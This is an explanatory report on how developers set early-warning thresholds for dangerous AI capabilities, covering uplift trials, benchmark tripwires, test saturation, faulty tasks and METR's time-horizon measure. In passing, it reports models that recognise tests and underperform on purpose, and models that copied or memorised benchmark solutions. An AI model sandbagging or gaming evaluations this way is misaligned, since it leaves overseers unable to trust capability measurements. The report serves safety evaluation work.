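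Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted the equation to real data, and little is available. They list nine evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks, but only one has public data, and several don't report the number of participants. Results for the same model also differ. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but a later Anthropic study of the same kind of task gives 1.5, and another, on reconstructing a virus, gives 1.3. The model's benchmark scores are the same in each case, so they can't explain the differences.

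The prediction is also least reliable when a model is better than all those in the earlier trials, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Vaccaro and colleagues propose running new trials as occasional checks and whenever the predicted uplift passes a limit. If the prediction is too low, the developer might skip the trial that would have revealed the error.

### Benchmark scores as tripwires

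A developer can also set an alarm without estimating harm. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones. Each company fills in a limit for each of several public benchmarks. If a model reaches any limit, the company must begin more thorough assessments.

The limits are deliberately low. For ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It leaves the limit blank, but a company following its advice might choose 45%. A model that scored 50% would probably not be dangerous, though it would still need a closer look because the test is only a rough guide to what the model could do in a laboratory.

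For the more thorough assessments, METR recommends publishing two scores for each dangerous ability. One is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The other is an early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the ability. If a dangerous model would probably score about 80% but might score as low as 60%, the early warning threshold should be below 60%. This margin allows for uncertainty about what the score means, but not for the time needed to respond.

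Companies have rarely published the test scores that would trigger a response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) identifies xAI as the only developer that had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but even it had not decided which scores would trigger which response. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had defined one of its AI research thresholds quite precisely in numbers but had not said how it would measure the quantity. They argue that indicators should correspond to the tests a company runs.

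### What uses up the warning time

A model can pass the alarm level the day after a test, and the developer won't find out until the next one. METR's template requires a full assessment at least every six months. It also requires one for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last model assessed. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If an ability doubles every four months, it will nearly triple between tests six months apart.

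Developers can shorten the gap by tracking easily measured signals during training, such as how well the model predicts scientific text. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that judging a finished model's abilities from an unfinished one is difficult. For a model close to a threshold, the full assessment tests whether it can overcome the main obstacles to an attack. This takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

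After the test, users may find better prompts or connect the model to better tools, so it can do more without further training. The difference between what the testers achieved and what others achieve later is called the elicitation gap. Letting the model use more tokens on each attempt has a similar effect. On the simulated company network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off.

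The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or treating test results as valid only for a limited time. Developers can estimate the margin from earlier models, but the estimate is less reliable when a new model differs greatly from them. Some models can also recognise a test and perform below their true ability, which a margin based on past progress doesn't cover.

Outsiders have even less time because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a trend based on release dates shows each ability later than it first appeared. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. The delay between internal use and release matters most for dangers that don't depend on a public release, such as the theft of a model's files or a model acting harmfully on its own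 during internal use.

The type of danger also affects how long safeguards take and when they must be ready. Protection against misuse by people with few resources can usually wait until shortly before release. Protection against theft must be in place earlier, and METR's template requires it before the developer creates a model that reaches the dangerous level of capability.

### How early the alarm must sound

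The following hypothetical example shows how these delays add up. A developer measures its models' time horizon and decides that a model would be dangerous at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The time horizon doubles every 4 months. Safeguards take 6 months to build, tests run every 3 months, and better elicitation after a test is worth one doubling, or another 4 months of progress. The alarm must therefore sound 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 months before measured scores would reach 160 hours. Thirteen months is 3.25 doublings, so the alarm level is:

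160 ÷ 2^(13/4) ≈ 17 hours

In the worst case, the time horizon reaches 17 hours just after a test and is about 28 hours by the next test, three months later. The developer then starts work on safeguards and finishes six months later, when its models' measured time horizon is 80 hours. Better elicitation could raise that to 160 hours, the level at which the developer needs the safeguards.

The same calculation works for any indicator that grows at a steady rate. If *D* is the danger level, *s* the time for safeguards, *g* the gap between tests, *d* the doubling time, and *e* the number of doublings gained from later elicitation, then:

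Alarm level = D ÷ 2^((s + g + e × d) / d)

If the doubling time is 7 months instead of 4, the alarm must sound 16 months early, because the doubling from better elicitation then equals 7 months of progress. But those 16 months contain fewer doublings, so the alarm level rises to about 33 hours.

| Doubling time | Safeguards take | Tests run every | Later elicitation adds | Alarm must come | Alarm level |
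|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 doubling | 13 months early | 17 hours |
| 7 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 doubling | 16 months early | 33 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 months | 1 doubling | 19 months early | 6 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 doubling | 11 months early | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 doublings | 17 months early | 8 hours |

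If safeguards take a year instead of six months in this example, the alarm level falls from 17 hours to 6, and many more harmless models will set off the alarm. If safeguards still take six months but tests are monthly, the alarm level rises to 24 hours. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can therefore test more often or prepare its safeguards in advance.

A mistake about the trend can also leave a developer unprotected. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of 7 months and sets the alarm at 33 hours, but the true doubling time is 4 months. Measured scores will reach 160 hours only about 9 months after they pass the alarm level. The developer needed 13 months, so the safeguards will be nearly four months late. If the developer makes the opposite mistake, the safeguards will be ready nearly seven months early.

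The calculation assumes steady progress, so it doesn't protect against a large jump by a single model. The test must also be able to measure capability at the alarm level. Anterola and colleagues thought METR's time-horizon measurements were close to saturation by May 2026, with only a few tasks left that the best models couldn't complete.

### False alarms and misses

A lower alarm level catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless ones. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, it is worth raising the alarm when:

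p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds about 2%. Most alarms will then be false even if the developer has chosen the level correctly. Suppose 2 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 12 alarms, about 10 of them false.

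Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to assess too many models, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running unnecessary tests. This argument is strong when an alarm means two more weeks of testing, but weaker when it halts a project or keeps a useful model from the public. Frequent false alarms could also lead staff to ignore them or a company to raise the alarm level.

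Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uplift trials. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Small trials can easily miss such an effect. If a model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial with eight people in each group would on average record about one success without the model and two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They therefore want researchers to show that the uplift is below a limit set beforehand, and don't accept the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety.

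That limit is still a matter of judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth detecting, while Anthropic has used a twofold uplift as its warning sign. A trial designed to detect a fivefold uplift could miss a twofold one.

### Precursor capabilities

Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by starting with mild responses to early signs. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends looking for precursor capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. In the hospital example, a model that can't move from one computer to another on an undefended practice network almost certainly can't reach the critical servers of a defended one.

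The developer can attach a different response to each skill. When a model first moves between undefended computers, the developer might start testing every month. When a model does this on a defended network, the developer could begin building safeguards, and it could restrict access once a model sometimes reaches the critical servers. The early alarms come often but cause little disruption, because the developer saves the most disruptive response, restricting access, for the strongest evidence.

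Apollo Research also wants developers to tell government AI security institutes about precursor capabilities as soon as they find them, before releasing the model. The institutes would then warn one another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes similar reporting for a government-run programme, with a large gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt development.

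On the simulated company network, the average number of steps completed rose from 11 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 16 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Neither model completed the whole attack, so a developer that counted only complete attacks would have seen no change. A tripwire at 15 steps would have alerted the developer in February, two months before Mythos Preview.

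Failing a test for a precursor skill is stronger evidence about whether a model can carry out an attack than passing it. If the attack requires that skill, a model without it can't succeed, but a model with it may still lack other necessary skills. METR's template uses such tests to rule out dangerous abilities, but only if the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort includes additional training and better tools, since an attacker who had stolen the model could use both.

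It is hard to know which skills are necessary. As in the hospital example, there may be several ways to complete a stage, and a model that fails at one may succeed at another. An attacker may also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at working out the details. Each would fail a test that required both skills, but an attacker using both models would have both.

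## How do you build a test suite that stays useful as models improve?

An alarm level is useful only while the test can still distinguish a model just below that level from one far above it. Models have outgrown some tests in little more than a year. Other tests had so many faulty tasks that their scores were misleading from the start.

### From an ability to a set of tasks

Designers start by writing down the ability they want to measure and what the test will leave out. In the hospital example, the ability would be extending access from one computer to the critical servers of a defended network without an expert's help. The test would leave out other abilities, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% define what they measure. Almost half of those definitions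 concern ideas with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness.

The tasks should be a fair sample of the situations in which someone would use the ability. For the hospital, designers could list the common kinds of network and defence and draw tasks from each. About 12% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied entirely on data that was easy to get, which can distort the results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

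The suite should range from tasks that today's models do easily to tasks that none can do. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from undergraduate problems to a research-level Tier 4. The newer *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, goes further, with 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. On a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four models tested solved none.

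Next, people attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models. Their times and success rates measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on which models exist, and METR bases its time horizon on such timings. Only about a third of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed include a comparison with people.

Giving credit only for complete success can hide progress, whether the task is a ten-step attack or a software repair. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, gives the model a description of a fault that programmers have already fixed in a public software project, along with the code from before the fix. The model's repair must pass the tests that the old code failed and those it already passed. If the repair fails one test, the model gets no credit. ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta in which a model rebuilds a program that it can run but not read, also records the share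 of tests passed.

Designers then check the tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that every ProgramBench test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This catches impossible tests and tests that accept anything, but it can't catch tests that accept only the original solution. To find those, designers need people to solve the task without having seen the answer.

A test suite also needs to close off shortcuts. ProgramBench removes the source code and the record of past changes, and blocks internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, some models copied the correct solution from a project's record of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index for this reason.

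Finally, designers keep some tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a collection of 338 problems, of which only twelve are public. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the others. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes public tasks taken from code whose licences discourage companies from using it in commercial products, and private tasks taken from start-ups' unpublished code. The drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

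### Why tasks must match the models

A task reveals little about a model that is almost certain to solve it or almost certain to fail it. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a task, statisticians measure how much the task reveals about its ability as:

Information = p × (1 − p)

This formula assumes that a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

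| Chance of solving the task | Information | Tasks needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.01 | 25 |

The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of solving each easy task and a 50% chance of solving each hard one. A better model raises the chance on hard tasks to 70%. Two suites of 100 tasks would measure them very differently:

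| | 90 easy tasks, 10 hard | 50 easy tasks, 50 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Total information about the first model | 3.4 | 13.0 |
| 95% range for its chance on a hard task | 26–74% | 37–63% |
| Its expected score | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Expected score of the better model | 96.6 | 84.8 |
| Expected gain, in standard errors | 1.0 | 2.1 |

With only ten hard tasks, the gain is about as large as the random variation between runs, so a tester could easily miss it, but with fifty the tester would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. Both suites are the same size, but 90 of the tasks in the first provide less information together than four hard ones.

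Designers include tasks that no current model can solve so that the suite will have tasks of the right difficulty for later models, though these add almost nothing to today's measurement. The suite needs more of them when models improve faster, and the hardest tasks are usually the most expensive to write and check.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. To see whether testers can still tell the top models apart, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

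R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random variation. On a benchmark with 400 tasks, scores of 92% and 88% give an *S* of about 0.84. If the fifth model scored 75% instead, *S* would be about 0.11.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an *S* of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation. This share depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of tasks, but they divide by its square root to prevent a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the 400-task benchmark above would have an *S* of 0.03 instead of 0.84. They sort benchmarks into five saturation categories, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they tried the usual formula,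 although the ranking by saturation hardly changed. Their evidence for the ranking is therefore stronger than their evidence that about half of the benchmarks are highly saturated.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling. If the top five models all scored about 40%, the index would be high even though most tasks remained unsolved. The benchmark could still provide evidence that models lack an ability.

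Some design choices seemed to slow saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, though this partly follows from the saturation formula, because more tasks reduce the standard error. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the difference between age groups wasn't statistically significant.

Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no measurable difference, and neither did keeping the test private. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the tasks regularly and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

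Recent cases show how little time there can be for this:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 80.9%, by February 2026 | 6 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3%, by July 2026 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

In January 2026, the best model solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, the leading score was 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that in September GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

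Part of the rise came from a correction in June, which raised scores across the board but left the rankings much the same. Even so, Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. In the earlier example of a developer whose safeguards take six months to build, the alarm had to come 13 months before the danger level. A benchmark that saturated as quickly as Tier 4 could barely cover both the alarm point and the danger level.

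### Tasks that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude the faulty tasks in SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

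In about a third of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In nearly a fifth of the tasks, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics function, while the tests covered three.

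The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the 500 in the full benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Scores had risen by only six points in half a year, but this may be because models were running out of tasks they could fairly pass rather than because progress in coding ability had slowed.

Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original solutions or task descriptions, which they had probably seen in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, its reasoning referred to a feature that the software's developers had added in a later version.

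OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher, drawing on investigations by AI agents, judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks whose tests let incomplete repairs pass.

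If models failed every broken task, none could score above about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and models may also have memorized or copied solutions. A safety team can't tell from the score alone how much of it reflects coding ability.

Errors were even more common in FrontierMath, although expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. After an early second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

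A broken problem can look like a very hard one, because models fail both. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time, after allowing for errors in 10%. The true error rate was about four times that 10%, so many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been impossible to answer correctly.

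Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers and a developer sets its alarm at 60%. A model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will score 56%, and the alarm won't go off. As models go from solving half of the sound tasks to all of them, their scores will rise from 35% to 70% and then stop. If developers later repair the faulty tasks, scores can jump even if the model hasn't changed. Testers can avoid mistaking this jump for progress by rerunning older models on the corrected version.

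Errors in a test suite can distort estimates of how fast AI is changing even when they barely affect how models rank. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined scores from many benchmarks into one scale of ability to estimate how quickly AI was becoming cheaper for a given quality. Six of the benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones showed signs of possible contamination. Removing them left the models in almost exactly the same order (rank correlation 0.998), but under two of three statistical treatments, it cut the part of the estimated price decline that came from rising ability by about half.

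In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with known faults, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. The second score is especially useful for tracking trends, because testers can see whether models are improving at the same rate on the cleaner tasks as on the original ones.

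### What can be learned after saturation

When all the best models solve a task, testers can still compare how each one solved it. One model may go straight to the answer while another makes several mistakes and recovers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tests whether these differences reveal how the models would do on harder tasks.

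The researchers used old results to recreate saturation. For each half-year, they took tasks that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved, and collected transcripts (records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use) from new models that had also solved them. Another AI model compared the transcripts in pairs and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgements into predictions of how 16 new models would do on harder tasks. They measured ability with item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tasks on the same scale.

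| Area | Squared error without transcripts | Squared error with paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Paired comparisons reduced the average error by a factor of 5.3, although the improvement was statistically significant only for coding and cybersecurity when the researchers examined each area separately. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as their length, worked much less well. The prediction without transcripts was also easy to beat because it assumed no progress, giving every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Extending the recent trend would have been a tougher comparison.

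The method depends on detailed transcripts. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the method's error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies hide this reasoning from outsiders. Even without the reasoning, the method did better than the simple average for all six closed models the researchers tested on coding.

The judges' estimates were badly wrong in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and their mathematical ability rose sharply. The judges underestimated all five reasoning models in the test, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three non-reasoning models.

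Reliability is another way to distinguish models with similar scores. Models that succeed 95% and 99% of the time look almost the same on a benchmark, but the first would complete 20 such tasks in a row only 36% of the time, and the second 82%. Measuring the difference takes many attempts because failures are rare. In 100 attempts, a tester would expect five failures from the first model and one from the second.

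Testers can also compare how much it costs different models to reach the same score. Falling costs matter for safety because they let an attacker with a fixed budget make more attempts. But there is little historical data on cost per task. Zhu's price study relied on counts of the tokens each model needed, which Artificial Analysis had measured only once, in mid-2026, and these data weren't enough to establish a decline in the quality-adjusted cost per task. To get a usable trend, testers would have to record costs from the start, as Adamczewski and Bloom do by giving every model the same budget.

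### Does the test measure the ability it names?

A suite can have sound tasks and leave room for scores to rise, but still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

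Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their example, a set of school mathematics problems that many developers have used to measure reasoning. Solving a problem also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which skill the model lacked. Models also do much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

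They recommend measuring each component skill separately and analysing the errors. If a model in the hospital example failed because it put its answer in the wrong format, the test would not have measured its ability to attack a network. A fifth of the benchmarks in the review required structured answers, a requirement that can itself cause mistakes.

The review covers papers from leading academic conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A missing justification also doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since its designers may have made good choices without explaining them.

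OpenAI responded to the faults in its coding tests by calling for tasks that experts write privately to test models. Its GDPval benchmark of professional work already uses such tasks, and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This avoids some problems of automated tests, but it costs more and depends on the reviewers' judgement.

Other researchers use benchmark scores to test validity. A benchmark's scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability and differ from scores on tests of unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 benchmarks. The checks are hard to apply because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them.

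In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything beyond general ability, and found that the answer can depend on the method. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found no separate ability behind the four. Zhu also predicted a model's score on each benchmark from its other scores. Three underlying factors predicted slightly better than a single measure of general ability when the prediction methods were linear, but the single measure did better with methods based on decision trees.

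Prediction is the more relevant check for an early warning, because a safety team needs to know whether a score indicates what a model will be able to do elsewhere. However, Zhu's study predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and only for the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks. Testing whether any of these benchmarks predicts performance in real work would require results from outside the leaderboard.

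## What does the time horizon measure, and how far can it be trusted?

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long tasks take a skilled person, which is easier to understand than a benchmark score for someone who doesn't know the benchmark. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR doesn't count how long the model itself takes.

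Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's chart of horizons against release dates has since become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and some people compare it to the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that each point on the chart is a statistical estimate rather than a physical quantity. The estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, how it timed people, and what curve it fitted.

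### From timed people to a curve

METR starts with a suite of software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks.

Software engineers then make timed attempts at the tasks, with the same instructions as the models. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). If three engineers succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. A fourth engineer who gives up after three hours doesn't affect the result. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

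Next, each model attempts the tasks several times without help, and the scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. They equal 0 when *p* is 50% and about 1.39 when *p* is 80%. A more capable model has a higher *a*. The slope, *b*, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

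The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are 0, which is 2^(a/b) minutes. Dividing this by 2^(1.39/b) gives the 80% horizon. For example, if *a* is 5 and *b* is 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 320 minutes and the 80% horizon about 65 minutes. The same curve gives the model's chance of success at any other length:

| Time a person needs | Log-odds | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
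| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 95% |
| 65 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 320 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −0.9 | 28% |
| 40 hours | −1.7 | 15% |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If *b* were 0.4 and the 50% horizon were still 320 minutes, the 80% horizon would be only 29 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar gap on METR's original suite. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest METR had measured until then. But its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two results differed so much because the model had improved mainly on long tasks.

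### How new tasks changed the trend

To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. For example, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months.

Both horizons come from Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR released in January 2026. On the original suite, the same models had horizons of 5.4 and 289 minutes, which works out at one doubling every 5.6 months. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

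| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 | 110–1,268 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

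Older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weak confirmation, since METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

These differences change a developer's estimate of how long it has. If it considers a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, as in the earlier example, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 4.9 doublings below the danger level. Models would reach that level in 27 months at the original suite's growth rate since 2023, 21 months at the new suite's rate since 2023, and 14 months at the new suite's rate since 2024.

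METR also switched to different software for running the tests. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did slightly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. This difference explains little of the change in the horizons. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals about 39 days of progress.

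### When the tasks ran out

METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to locate the model's 50% point. By early 2026, it had few tasks that models usually failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The new suite had 31 longer tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

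Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, so the apparent acceleration may have been noise. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At a doubling time of four months, 5 and 66 hours are 15 months of progress apart.

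Comparisons between models are more reliable than such wide intervals suggest. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random, to account for how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. When two models attempt the same tasks, much of this error affects both estimates similarly. METR could therefore be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 without knowing whether Opus 4.6's horizon was 8 hours or 40.

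In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. A developer with an alarm set at 17 hours, as in the earlier example, could not have used this suite to tell whether Mythos Preview had just reached that level or gone far beyond it.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the chart on 20 November, with a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

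A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days that METR had found for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a new acceleration. METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months, not the four months that press coverage attributed to the original chart and used for comparison. Doubling times are comparable only if they cover the same period and tasks.

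METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability. Its researchers graded the designs, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In Faisal's account, no model cleared the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

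One explanation for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This works well when a program can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to pursue, where success may not be clear for months. The time horizon is measured on tasks that a program can check, so it may rise faster than a model's judgment improves.

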